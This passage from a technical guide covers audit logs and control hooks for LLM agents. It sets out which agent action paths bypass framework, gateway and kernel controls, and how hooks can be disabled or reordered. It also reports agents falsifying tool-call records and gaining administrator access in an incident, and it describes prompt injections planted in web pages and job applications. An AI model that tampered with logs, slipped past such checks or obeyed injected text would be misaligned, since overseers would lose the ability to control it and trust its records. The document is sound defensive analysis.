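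- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board but can't rule it out.
- Nobody could rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and locked it away.

METR needed both of its sources to estimate the size of the second gap. It drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it.

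The reports differ on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that a recorded tool call or its output was false. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, though it may have missed subtler ones. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received, but METR guesses that a grading model would have used similar transcripts, which makes that explanation less convincing.

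According to METR, the agents couldn't use this kind of tampering to receive output that was missing from the transcript. The false entries were therefore an accurate record of what the model was shown, even though they were wrong about what the tools had done. A hash chain would have preserved these entries, and only a record from the system that carried out the action could have exposed them.

The volume of text was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading and used about $400,000 worth of API credits. The agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart.

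The choice of records affected the findings too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for contact with the message board, including some from the first set, and METR revised its report substantially. A search for known signs of an attack tends to miss agents that behaved in ways nobody had thought to search for.

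### A log of every secret

The detail that makes a log useful to investigators also makes it dangerous to keep, so the log needs the same restrictions as the most sensitive text in it. The shop's log would contain every account record the agent opened, the fraud field, and any password a tool returned. The log at Ana's investment firm would contain the takeover file. If twenty engineers can read that log, they can read the file, even though the firm allows only Ana and Ben to see it.

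If the recorder runs after the hook that masks account numbers, it stores only the masked text. This protects customers and still gives an accurate record of what the model received. But to check whether the hook masked the right text, the shop also needs the original, at least for a short time.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to such logs whenever they contain personal data. An organisation may keep them, but it must have a legal basis and a stated purpose, limit the data to what that purpose needs, protect the data, and not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. A possible future need is a poor reason to keep every customer's complete record. Investigating complaints is a better one, and although the regulation sets no general time limit, this purpose suggests one, since most complaints arrive within a few months.

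Customers can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. Exceptions include data that the law requires the company to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. Such requests are hard to fulfil if the log stores the full context at every call, because the same account record may appear in dozens of places. If the recorder stores each message once, the shop has only one copy to delete, but it still has to find that copy. SeeCtx, for example, has a command that deletes one run of an agent, but a customer may appear in many runs, so the shop would need an index by customer.

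Replacing a name or number with a hash usually doesn't take the data outside the GDPR, because the company can often still connect the hash to a person. Deleting both the text and the random value used in its hash comes much closer to doing so. The rest of the record may still identify the customer, as "ticket-4182" does while the ticket system keeps the ticket.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The GDPR limits what a company may keep, but the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires some companies to keep logs. The duties below apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to education, and AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if they sell such systems in the EU or people there use the output.

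An agent that answers questions about parcels would normally fall outside both groups. If the shop used the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent would be high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A shop that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

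| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, through the design | People can monitor the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |

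These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and many web pages still give that date. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

These articles don't expressly require a company to store the full context of each model call. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks, to monitor the system after its release, and to let deployers monitor its operation. It prescribes specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Those systems' logs must include the input data that led to a match. The legislators required input data for this one kind of system, which suggests that they didn't mean to require it for all.

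However, the risk with an agent often lies in its context, as when a job application contains hidden instructions to rank its author first. A log that records only "application read, score 9" would do little to help anyone identify that risk. A provider could meet the purpose of Article 12 without recording the full text, for example by logging the origin of each part, the checks and their results, and a reference to the stored application. Regulators and courts haven't yet had to decide how much a log must record.

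Article 14 concerns people who oversee the system while it is in use, so a log that someone reads three months later can't satisfy it alone. The same information can still help overseers during use, for example by showing them that a score came from a call in which the injection check failed, which gives them a reason to override the score. Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust automatic output too much, which is a danger when they approve dozens of requests a day.

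The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. How this exception applies to an agent's context is unsettled. A company that writes full contexts into its required log will probably have to keep them for six months, including personal data that it would otherwise delete sooner. It can reduce this problem by storing the contexts separately, with a shorter retention period, and putting only their hashes in the log, provided that the log still serves the purposes in Article 12 after the contexts are deleted.

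## Context and actions that pass no hook

An auditor in the innermost `wrap_model_call` hook can log everything the shop's application sends to the model provider, but not text that enters the context inside the provider's service, where none of the shop's code runs. An agent can also write a file or open a network connection without making a tool call that a hook could check.

### Tools that run inside the provider's service

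Suppose the shop's agent uses Claude, and a developer turns on Anthropic's web search so that the agent can look up courier delays. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists four tools that run on Anthropic's servers: web search, web fetch, code execution and a search for further tools. The shop's own tools need a new request after each tool call, so the hooks run again each time. Anthropic's tools can run several times within one request. The third model call on ticket 4182 might then go like this:

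1. The `wrap_model_call` hook reads the request, finds nothing wrong and passes it on.
2. The model requests a search for the courier's name. Anthropic runs it and adds the results to the context.
3. The model reads the results and requests a second search, which Anthropic also runs.
4. The model requests the shop's reply tool, and the response goes back to the shop.

The hook before the model call ran once, before either search. If a web page contained an injection, the injection is already in the model's context. The search queries were also sent without a check, so the shop could not have blocked one that contained the customer's name. The hook before the reply tool still runs and can check the recipient and the text.

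The shop can't scan the search results afterwards either. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each result includes the page's address, title and date in readable form, but the content is encrypted. The application has to send this content back unchanged in later requests, where Anthropic decrypts it for the model. If a rewriting hook edits the encrypted content, the request fails. Citations in the answer quote at most 150 characters from a source, which is too little text to search for an injection.

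Web fetch is easier to inspect. In an example in Anthropic's *Server tools*, the response includes the full text of the fetched page. A hook could scan that text after the model has read it but before the shop runs any tool the model requested.

In newer versions of web search, the model writes code to filter the results and reads only the code's output. A developer can leave the search blocks out of the response to save space, but an auditor would then lose the list of pages. According to Anthropic, these versions also don't qualify for Zero Data Retention by default, because the filtering code runs on Anthropic's servers. An organization that relies on Zero Data Retention has to turn the filtering off.

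Sometimes the application regains control before one of Anthropic's tools has run. This can happen when a long series of searches reaches a limit, or when the model requests a web page and one of the shop's own tools together. A gate could then read the page's address before the fetch. But this depends on what the model requests, so the shop can't rely on it.

Limiting the search tool in advance is a more dependable control. The application can give Anthropic a list of allowed domains and a maximum number of searches. If the shop allows only the courier's domain, a search can't bring a stranger's blog into the context, though it could still bring in a comment that a stranger left on the courier's site.

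According to OpenAI's *websocket events*, the response includes the output of code the model ran, the results of file searches and the sources of web searches only if the application requests them. An auditor using the default settings would therefore record that a file search happened but not what the model read. This omission may also explain the file search in issue 889, since the framework doesn't run such tools itself.

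### History that the request only refers to

A request doesn't have to contain the conversation. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes how an application can send only the new message and the ID of an earlier response or stored conversation. At the fourth call on ticket 4182, the request might contain just the ID and the result of the reply tool. The model would still receive the ticket and the account record, but a gateway that searched the request for an account number wouldn't find one.

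Leaving stored messages out of a request can reverse the usual advantage of a gateway over a framework hook. With one setting, Pydantic AI refers to an earlier OpenAI response and omits the messages OpenAI already holds. If it removes them after its hooks run, a hook would receive the whole conversation, while the gateway would receive only the end of it. A team can check this by testing its own version of Pydantic AI.

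A gate could recover the missing history by fetching it before each model call, which would add a network request each time. OpenAI's *Input Items* describes a request that lists the input of a given response. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to items in a stored conversation.

Comparing token counts is an easier way to detect context that a hook missed. OpenAI bills for all the earlier input again at each call, even when the request refers to it only by an ID. If a hook read 200 tokens and OpenAI billed for 9,000 input tokens, the hook missed most of the context.

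When a request refers to an earlier response, OpenAI carries over the stored messages but not the standing instructions in that response's `instructions` field. If the framework sent the €50 refund limit in this field only on the first call, the model wouldn't receive it on the second, and a hook that reported it missing would be right. If the shop had put the limit in an ordinary message, the model would still receive it from the stored history, and the same report would be a false alarm.

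Compaction can make the history unreadable even to the shop. As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI can compact a conversation on its own servers once it passes a length the developer has set. OpenAI then carries the earlier history forward in an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". LangChain's summary can also lose the employee's "no refund on this one", but someone can read the summary and notice. With OpenAI's server-side compaction, the shop would have to keep its own copy of the instruction and add it again after each compaction, or compact the conversation in its own framework instead.

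The encrypted item can also contain tool declarations. If a developer adds a tool during the conversation and automatic compaction follows, the model can still call that tool, but a hook wouldn't find a readable description of it. For tool servers that OpenAI contacts itself, the item keeps only a label. The application has to supply the server's address and credentials again, so a hook can check them each time.

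### Added instructions and trained habits

Providers also add their own text. When a request includes tools, Anthropic adds a system prompt that enables the model to use them. As of 22 November 2026, this prompt was normally 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 675 for Claude Opus 4.7, so switching models can change the context even if the shop's request stays the same. These instructions are probably harmless, but they mean that a hash of the request doesn't identify the model's full context.

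Training affects what the model does without adding anything to the context. For common jobs such as editing files, Anthropic publishes tool definitions that it used in training, with thousands of successful examples. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, but nothing in the text of the requests explains the difference. A hook that inspects the entire context can likewise miss a bad habit that the model learned in training.

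### Sub-agents with their own loop

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It has its own context and makes its own model calls, and the agent that started it usually receives only its final report.

Suppose the shop's agent asks a sub-agent to read five courier pages to find out what happened to the parcel. One page contains an injection, and the sub-agent reports: "The courier has confirmed the loss. Customers in this situation receive a full refund." The main agent's hook can read this report, but the report looks like an ordinary finding, and the hostile text isn't in the main agent's context. To catch the injection, the shop has to run the same hook on the sub-agent's calls.

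A hook in the application can't inspect a sub-agent's context if the sub-agent runs at the provider. OpenAI documents a beta feature in which one agent requests another and passes it a task as either readable text or encrypted content. If the task is encrypted, the application can't read even that.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists sub-agents, plugins and outside tool servers among the extensions that can give an agent more power than its user expected. The authors' software runs agents on the user's own computer and handles permissions for all of these extensions in one place. They present it as a way to make agents easier to control and inspect, and do not claim that it formally guarantees safety.

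### Tools that skip the tool hook

Even a tool that runs on the shop's own machine may pass no hook. In March 2026, OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK said that tool guardrails apply only to functions the developer defines, not to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. A team could therefore put a guardrail on every function it wrote and still leave its most powerful tool, the shell, unchecked.

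Checks from outside vendors inherit such gaps and sometimes have more. Arcjet's list of what its checks for the same SDK don't cover includes the shell and computer tools, MCP tools, and agents used as tools.

### Fifteen ways for an agent to act

Documentation can list known gaps, but a control's own log can't reveal an action that never reached it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, a study from November, therefore compared what controls recorded with what the operating system recorded. They sorted each action into one of three outcomes:

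- **Checked** means that the action passed a point where the control makes a decision. The control may have allowed or refused it.
- **Bypassed** means that the action took effect without passing such a point.
- **Prevented** means that something outside the control's rules blocked the action, such as a firewall.

The independent record came from the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Linux has a feature called eBPF that lets administrators attach small monitoring programs to the kernel. The researchers used one such program, Tracee, to record what actually happened.

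They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect, then worked out which positions could check each path. In this table, "framework" means checks inside the agent's own process, including hooks before a tool call.

| Action path | Which positions should check it |
|---|---|
| A tool that only computes something in memory | Framework |
| A file or network operation by the framework's own process | Kernel |
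| A program that a tool starts and waits for | Framework, kernel |
| A program that keeps running after the tool call ends | Kernel |
| A network connection that isn't a call to a tool server | Kernel; a network block prevents it |
| A helper program on the same machine that acts for the agent | Kernel |
| A tool server reached over the network | Gateway, framework, kernel |
| A local tool server reached through a pipe | Gateway for all tools, framework, kernel |
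| A local tool server reached another way | Gateway for all tools, framework, kernel |
| A tool that itself calls a tool server | Kernel; a gateway if the inner call goes through it |
| A sub-agent | Kernel; the others if the sub-agent shares or inherits the checks |
| A job handed to a scheduler or similar service | Kernel, if it monitors the place where the job later runs |
| Model output that the framework acts on without a tool call | Kernel; a network block prevents network effects |
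| Another kind of request to a tool server, such as reading a stored prompt | Kernel; a gateway if it evaluates such requests |
| A request from a tool server back to the framework | Kernel |

Five paths bypass every hook position outside the kernel: operations by the framework's own process, local helpers, scheduled jobs, programs that keep running, and requests from a tool server. On these paths, a framework hook fails the first requirement for a reference monitor, which is that the system always invokes the monitor.

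Some of these entries are debatable. The example for operations by the framework's own process is Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files. But Toyoda and colleagues also list Claude Code among the systems with permission checks. If those checks cover file edits, the framework checks the request, though not each file operation that follows. A hook that runs after the model call could also read output that the framework is about to act on without a tool call. The analysis doesn't count this because it considers only checks on tool calls.

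The list also leaves out tools that run at the model provider. The shop's kernel can't record a search on Anthropic's servers.

### Eight places to put a control

Toyoda and colleagues compared eight arrangements, ranging from no control to a control in the kernel. The counts below include only paths that an arrangement should check or prevent without further conditions.

| Arrangement | What it can read | Paths checked | Paths prevented |
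|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for network tool servers | Contents of tool requests | 1 | 0 |
| The same gateway, with other network access blocked | Contents of tool requests | 1 | 1 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other network access blocked | Contents of tool requests | 3 | 1 |
| The framework's own permission checks | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 | 0 |
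| Permission checks plus a gateway for network tool servers | Both of the above | 5 | 0 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | Argument values | 5 | 0 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and the history of processes | 13 | 0 |

A control in the kernel covers the most paths but gets the least information about each action. If the shop's agent emails ten addresses to a stranger, the control might record a connection to the mail server, but it wouldn't receive the tool's name, the customer's session or the text of the email. It also records activity from other programs on the machine, so someone has to work out which events belong to the agent.

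Most existing products use the positions with narrow coverage. Toyoda and colleagues found many gateways and in-process controls but only one kernel system that enforces rules on agents. They classified CaMeL, FIDES, LlamaFirewall and NeMo Guardrails as running inside the agent's process, based on those systems' documentation. FIDES can therefore use a provenance label to block an email that goes through its gate, but it can't block a connection that a program opens on its own.

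### What happened to the 15 test actions

The researchers then built all eight arrangements and ran 15 actions in each. To keep the actions identical, a test program replayed them through a real framework, Pi 1.0.4, with no language model involved. Before each test, the program attempted a forbidden action and continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up could have been mistaken for one that missed actions.

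Microsoft's governance toolkit supplied the main gateway, and Pi supplied the checks inside the framework. The kernel control was a research system called ActPlane.

The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths. Seven of the actions were calls to tool servers, over the network or through a pipe. Two were direct network connections, and the other six wrote files, started programs or accessed credentials.

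| Arrangement | Tool calls over the network | Tool calls through a pipe | Direct connections (2) | Files, programs and credentials (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway with network block | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Gateway for all tools with network block | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Framework, with or without a gateway | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
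| Kernel (ActPlane) | Bypassed | Bypassed | One checked, one bypassed | Checked |

When the team combined the framework's permission checks with a gateway, eight of the 15 actions still took effect unchecked. The other seven were tool calls that the permission checks already covered on their own. The gateway only added information about those calls, such as the full request.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude more generally that combining controls outside the kernel adds information rather than coverage. This is true for the five paths that all those controls miss, but it is too broad as a rule. By their analysis, a company that adds framework checks to a gateway gains coverage of programs that tools start, and one that adds a network block to framework checks prevents direct connections.

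A kernel control can in principle cover 13 paths, including all three kinds of tool server, but ActPlane covered far fewer. It missed all seven tool calls because it doesn't monitor the operations they use, and it missed one of the two network connections because of a documented gap. It did kill one forbidden program as it started, so it can enforce a rule as well as record events. Version 0.1.8 failed to load on two of the kernel versions the researchers tried.

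These results support combining kernel and framework checks more than they support adding a gateway. The framework checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions if neither had interfered with the other, but the researchers didn't run that combination.

The researchers chose the 15 actions to represent different routes, so the figure of eight out of 15 doesn't mean that half of what agents do goes unchecked. A support agent that only calls tool servers would have far fewer unchecked actions than a coding agent that constantly runs programs. The tests confirm the analysis for only four paths. The results for the other 11, including four of the five that bypass everything outside the kernel, come from reasoning about the designs.

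According to the analysis, framework checks should cover programs that a tool starts, but in the tests, actions that started programs bypassed those checks. Toyoda and colleagues don't list starting a program through a tool among the four paths they tested, so the replay probably started these programs directly. If so, we can't tell from the test whether a framework would catch an ordinary request to run a program.

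The study also doesn't measure whether the controls allow and block the right actions. An action counts as checked even if a badly written rule lets it through. For example, an email containing ten customers' addresses would count as fully covered if the gateway checked and approved it.

### Restricting the network, programs and credentials

A team can also limit what the agent can do, whether or not its actions pass through a hook. These limits don't depend on recognising an injection or interpreting a tool call.

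A network block stops every connection except those to approved destinations. In the guardscope tests, kernel records confirmed that it prevented both direct connections. If it covers the agent's whole environment, it also applies to a program that keeps running after its tool call ends, which no framework hook would check again. But the shop has to approve some destinations, such as its mail server, and an agent can misuse those, as OpenAI's agents did with the package server before the Hugging Face break-in.

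The shop's network block has no effect on searches that run at the provider. Those need the provider's own list of allowed domains.

Limits on programs control which programs the agent can start and which folders those programs can reach. A support agent probably needs no other programs, so the shop can forbid them all and close several of the 15 paths. A coding agent has to run tests and install packages, and any program it is allowed to run can start further actions. Its limits will be looser, so kernel records are more useful there.

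Credentials are the keys and passwords that let an agent use other systems. The database or payment service checks them itself, so their limits hold even if a request arrives by a path nobody had listed. For ticket 4182, the shop could issue a credential that opens only this customer's account and expires after ten minutes. The injected sentence is an instruction to retrieve the last ten customers' addresses, and the database would block access to nine of them even if the model followed it and every hook failed. The assistant in the Supabase demonstration had no such limit on its credentials.

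An agent can still use a narrow credential for the wrong purpose. Jin and colleagues call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses a legitimate power for someone who shouldn't benefit from it. The agent needs the customer's address to answer the ticket, but it could send that address to the wrong person. The shop would also need to check the recipient.

If the agent's process holds the database credential, a program the agent starts may be able to read it and contact the database directly. The guardscope actions that accessed credentials bypassed every position outside the kernel. A tool server on another machine can hold the credential instead and expose only the operations the agent needs.

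### Why the full context doesn't limit the damage

Even if the shop runs its own model, uses no sub-agents and records every word of every context, it can't tell from the context how much harm an action could do. Much of the outcome depends on things outside the context.

A tool's code does not pass through any hook. Anthropic points out that Claude receives only a tool's description and the results it returns, not its implementation. The context for a refund might contain the description "Refund a customer" and the arguments "ticket 4182, €40". If the payment service is slow to respond, the tool's code might try again and pay the customer twice. A company that runs an outside tool server could also change the tool's code without changing its description, so the same context could lead to a different action the next day.

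The context can also go out of date before the agent acts. An employee might refund the customer by hand after the agent has read the account record but before it calls the refund tool. The context would then justify a payment that the customer had already received. Other systems may also react to what the agent does. For example, an email to a supplier might trigger an automatic order.

If the payment service accepts at most €50 per ticket from the agent's credential, and the shop receives 400 tickets a day, the agent can pay out at most €20,000 a day through that service. This maximum holds even if the context contains an undetected injection or the tool's code repeats a payment, provided that the service counts repeated payments towards the limit and the agent cannot create tickets. The shop would probably also want a lower daily cap, since few of those 400 customers are owed a refund.

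## Who installs the hooks and who can switch them off

Someone with access can raise a payment limit or remove a hook, which leaves the shop less protected. If the shop hired a contractor to build its support agent, five parties have some control over the checks on that agent or an interest in them.

| Party | At the shop | What it can add | What it can reorder or remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework developer | The makers of LangChain or ADK | Hook positions and built-in checks | Either of these, in a new version |
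| Agent author | The contractor | Hooks in the agent's code | Any hook set in that code |
| Deploying organisation | The shop's security team | A gateway, and hooks in settings it administers | Its own checks; the contractor's only by changing the agent's code |
| Model provider | Anthropic or OpenAI | Checks on its own servers | Its own checks |
| Outside auditor | A firm that reviews how the shop protects data | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

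The framework developer can weaken a check without editing it. For example, since version 0.8.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a failed policy lookup in a local MCP tool may no longer end the run. The model provider has no access to the shop's hooks, but it can move a tool such as web search to its own servers, where those hooks don't run.

### What an auditor can conclude from a hook

Suppose the injection check refuses too many harmless tickets in March. The contractor comments out the line that registers it, intending to restore it on Monday, but forgets until June. In July an auditor reads the agent's code and finds the check in place. The log has no alarms for the spring, but if the check records only refusals, the log would look the same if the check had been running and found nothing to refuse.

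If the check records every decision, the gap shows up as missing entries. But the contractor's code also writes those entries, so a contractor who wanted to hide the gap could have the agent record "allow" for every call without running the detector. The auditor's evidence therefore depends on the honesty and care of the contractor under review.

A gateway run by the security team provides stronger evidence because the contractor can't change its settings. To switch off a check, the contractor would have to ask that team, and the request would probably leave a trace. This works only if the agent has no other route to the model provider. The shop can ensure this by blocking other connections and keeping the provider's key on the gateway, so a direct call from the agent would fail. The security team could still switch off the check, so the auditor should also ask for a history of the gateway's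 settings.

A hook inside the framework provides weaker evidence than the gateway, but it can check some things better. It can identify the memory component as the source of last year's refund policy, whereas the gateway receives the policy as an ordinary user message. The shop may want to use the framework hook to catch problems and the gateway to prove that a check took place.

An auditor with no access to either can still test them. Each week the shop could file a ticket containing a harmless test injection, and the auditor could confirm that the agent refused it. In the guardscope study, Toyoda and colleagues similarly attempted a forbidden action before each test. A weekly ticket would have exposed the missing check within days. The wording should vary, or the contractor could write a rule that catches only the test.

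### Hooks on one agent or on all of them

In Google's ADK, a developer attaches callbacks to an agent when creating it. According to Google's undated page *Callbacks*, the framework checks whether that agent has a callback for the current step. Suppose the shop's reception and refunds agents both have a callback that removes account numbers. The contractor later adds a gift card agent and forgets the callback. Agents without callbacks are normal, so nothing would warn the contractor, and the new agent would send account numbers to the provider.

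Google recommends plugins, another way to extend ADK, over callbacks for security rules because plugins are more modular and flexible. Registering a check once for a whole application also has an administrative advantage, because the author of the next agent doesn't have to remember to add it. Whoever controls the application's start-up code could still leave the check out, so the shop should test it on each new agent.

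Docker Agent, which runs agents defined in configuration files, has hooks that differ in who can turn them off. Docker's undated *Hooks* describes a built-in hook that shortens very large tool results, which no configuration can remove. Another built-in hook removes passwords and keys from the context. It is on by default, but the agent's author can turn it off with one setting. Users can also define global hooks that apply to every agent they run, and no individual agent can suppress them.

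Those global hooks protect a user from an agent's author, but they don't give an employer control over the user. Docker Agent reads them from the user's own configuration folder, and a command-line option makes it use a different folder. An employee could probably avoid a company hook by pointing the program at an empty folder. Outside tools install a hook by adding a file to the same configuration folder, and deleting the file uninstalls the hook. An agent that has a shell tool and runs under the employee's account might be able to delete the file itself. Docker Agent also skips a malformed file and logs a warning, so a typing error in a company's audit hook would disable it.

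An agent's author can even change when a global hook runs. Docker Agent runs the agent's own hooks first and the global ones afterwards, but if two definitions are identical, it runs them once, at the earlier position. Suppose the user has a global hook that masks account numbers before each model call:

1. The author copies the definition of that hook exactly into the agent's file.
2. Below it, the author adds a hook that inserts an old ticket into the messages.
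3. Docker Agent runs the masking hook once, in the agent's position.
4. The next hook inserts the old ticket, which contains an account number.
5. The provider receives the number.

Without step 1, the masking hook would have run after the old ticket arrived. An author could cause this by accident, for instance by pasting in a hook the company recommends. Hooks with different names don't count as identical, but this doesn't help if the author copies the name too.

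### What child agents inherit in Azure SRE Agent

Only administrators can configure hooks in Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating faults in cloud systems. According to Microsoft's undated page *Agent Hooks*, an administrator can attach a hook to the main agent, to a custom agent, or to the whole installation. Microsoft calls installation-wide hooks "user-global", although ordinary users can't configure them. Customers can't disable the system hooks that Microsoft installs, such as a guard for read-only operation.

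The main agent can start child agents, which inherit only some of these hooks. For example, if checkout is slow on the shop's Azure-hosted website, the main agent might start a child agent to examine the database server.

| Hook | Does it run in the main agent? | Does it run in the child? |
|---|---|---|
| System and user-global hooks before and after tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| System and user-global hooks at the start and end of a run | Yes | No |
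| Hooks attached to the main agent | Yes | No, though they can check the call that starts the child |
| Hooks attached to the child | No | Yes |

If the shop attached a hook against deleting files only to the main agent, the hook could check the request to start the child agent but none of the child's commands. A user-global hook that runs before tool calls would check both.

A child also can't pause to ask a person for approval. If a hook requests approval before a tool call, the call is blocked, which is safe but may leave the fault unrepaired. If a hook requests approval after the call, the tool has already run, but Microsoft's software withholds the result and instructs the child to try another approach. If the tool restarted the database server, the child might restart it again by another method because it never received confirmation that the first attempt worked.

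The order in which hooks run can prevent a rule meant for the whole installation from being applied. System hooks run first, then the agent's own, then the user-global ones, and the sequence ends as soon as one hook denies the call or requests approval. Suppose a hook on the main agent requests approval for every database command, and a user-global hook forbids deleting customer tables. When the agent proposes to delete one, the main agent's hook requests approval from an employee, and the user-global hook never runs. If the employee approves without reading closely, the deletion goes ahead despite the rule. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on a user-global hook as a final backstop.

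An extra hook can also prevent later hooks from reading the conversation transcript, because only the first hook to run on an event can read it. A user-global hook that uses the conversation to evaluate tool calls would lose the transcript once someone attached another hook to the main agent for the same event.

Hooks can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. A hook that runs a script can return "allow", which approves a tool call even if the installation's access policy forbids it. A later hook can still deny the call, and the system logs every override. An auditor should therefore treat each hook as a possible exception to the policy, and permission to write hooks as permission to override it.

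Some hooks in the configuration may do nothing. A hook meant to run before tool calls needs a pattern naming the tools it applies to, and without one it never runs. If a hook's script crashes, the tool call goes ahead unless an administrator has set that hook to block on failure. Someone reading the settings could easily miss either problem, but a test would reveal it.

Azure SRE Agent has no hook before each model call, so it can't check the assembled context. The nearest substitute is the hook that runs after a tool call. It can withhold a whole result from the model but can't mask one number in it, and it doesn't cover what the user types. The hook at the start of a conversation receives the first message but can't stop the conversation from starting.

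### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

A company with agents in several frameworks may want one set of rules for all of them. Microsoft released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit for this purpose in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, its policy engine attaches to extension points that the frameworks already have:

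- In LangChain, it uses callback handlers.
- In CrewAI, it uses task decorators, which wrap code around a task.
- In ADK, it uses the plugin system.
- In Microsoft Agent Framework, it uses middleware.

Companies can write the rules in YAML, a common configuration file format, or in Rego or Cedar, policy languages that many companies already use to control access to cloud systems. The shop's security team could therefore write and review the €50 refund limit in a separate file, without reading the contractor's code.

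The engine can intercept only actions that pass through the extension point, although Help Net Security describes it as intercepting every agent action before execution. In the guardscope tests, the toolkit's gateway checked tool calls over the network but missed programs, files and direct connections. A task decorator could have a similar gap. If the check runs only once for a whole CrewAI task, the engine may decide before it receives the arguments for any of the tool calls in that task.

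The engine is also stateless, so it stores nothing between decisions. It can still enforce the refund limit, since each request contains the amount. But at Ana's investment firm, the decision about an email depends on whether the agent has opened the deal file, so other code would have to record that and include it in the request to the engine.

Microsoft, the vendor, reports that the engine's 99th-percentile latency is below 0.1 ms. That is plausible for a rule that compares a few values in memory, but it is a poor guide to how long it takes to inspect a context. OpenAI's default jailbreak check typically takes more than 15,000 times as long. The toolkit also defends against tampering with an agent's memory by taking a majority vote among several models. If these are language models, the vote will take far longer than 0.1 ms.

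The project includes more than 9,500 tests, but these are also the developer's own. Toyoda and colleagues independently tested which actions the toolkit's gateway checked, not how fast the policy engine decides.

How much the toolkit helps an auditor depends on who runs it. If the contractor installs it as a Python package inside the agent, the contractor can also remove it. On Microsoft's cloud, a company can run it as a sidecar, a separate program that runs alongside the agent. The security team could then manage the rules and keep the log. The agent still has to send its actions to the sidecar, so the shop would need to block any refund the sidecar hasn't approved.

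### One policy, different enforcement

Moving a rule between frameworks is risky even when the hooks have almost the same name. For example, the shop might take a script that refuses any refund above €50 and move it from `PreToolUse` in Azure SRE Agent to `pre_tool_use` in Docker Agent.

| | Azure SRE Agent `PreToolUse` | Docker Agent `pre_tool_use` | Docker Agent `tool_guard` |
|---|---|---|---|
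| When does it run? | Before tool calls that match its pattern | When the safety mode asks for approval, but not for automatically approved calls | Before the approval step |
| What happens by default if the check fails? | The tool runs | The tool is blocked | The tool is blocked |
| Can it change the arguments? | No | Yes | No |

In Docker Agent, the script would handle its own crashes more safely, but it would never run for refunds that the agent can make without approval, which are the ones that most need an automatic limit. The developer should instead use `tool_guard`, which Docker describes as a mandatory check. However, Docker's experimental WebAssembly version doesn't yet implement the mandatory tool checks.

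The rule against sending account numbers to the model provider is harder to move between products. Docker Agent has a hook that runs before each model call and can block the call or rewrite the messages, but by default it only produces a warning if it fails. Azure SRE Agent has no such hook. A company could honestly report that it applies the same policy in both products while Azure SRE Agent sends the provider account numbers that Docker Agent removes.

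Even within one product, the same answer can have opposite effects. In Azure SRE Agent, a script that returns `{"decision": "block"}` stops the tool call, but if a hook that uses a language model returns the same text, the call goes ahead, because that type of hook must use a field called `ok`.

*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that develop software for mobile networks, with hooks that check any action on critical equipment such as radios. It describes these hooks as portable across the major agent frameworks. The hooks are shell commands, which almost any framework can start. But a hook protects a radio only if the framework runs it before the action and blocks the action if the hook rejects it, so each framework needs to be tested separately.

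The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API, known as AuthZEN, standardises part of the exchange. *Back to the Future*, an undated post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a standard way for software to communicate with external services that make or enforce access decisions. With such an interface, the shop could replace its policy engine without rewriting every agent. AuthZEN doesn't specify when a framework has to request a decision, how much of the context to include, or what to do if no answer arrives. Azure SRE Agent and Docker Agent differ on these points.

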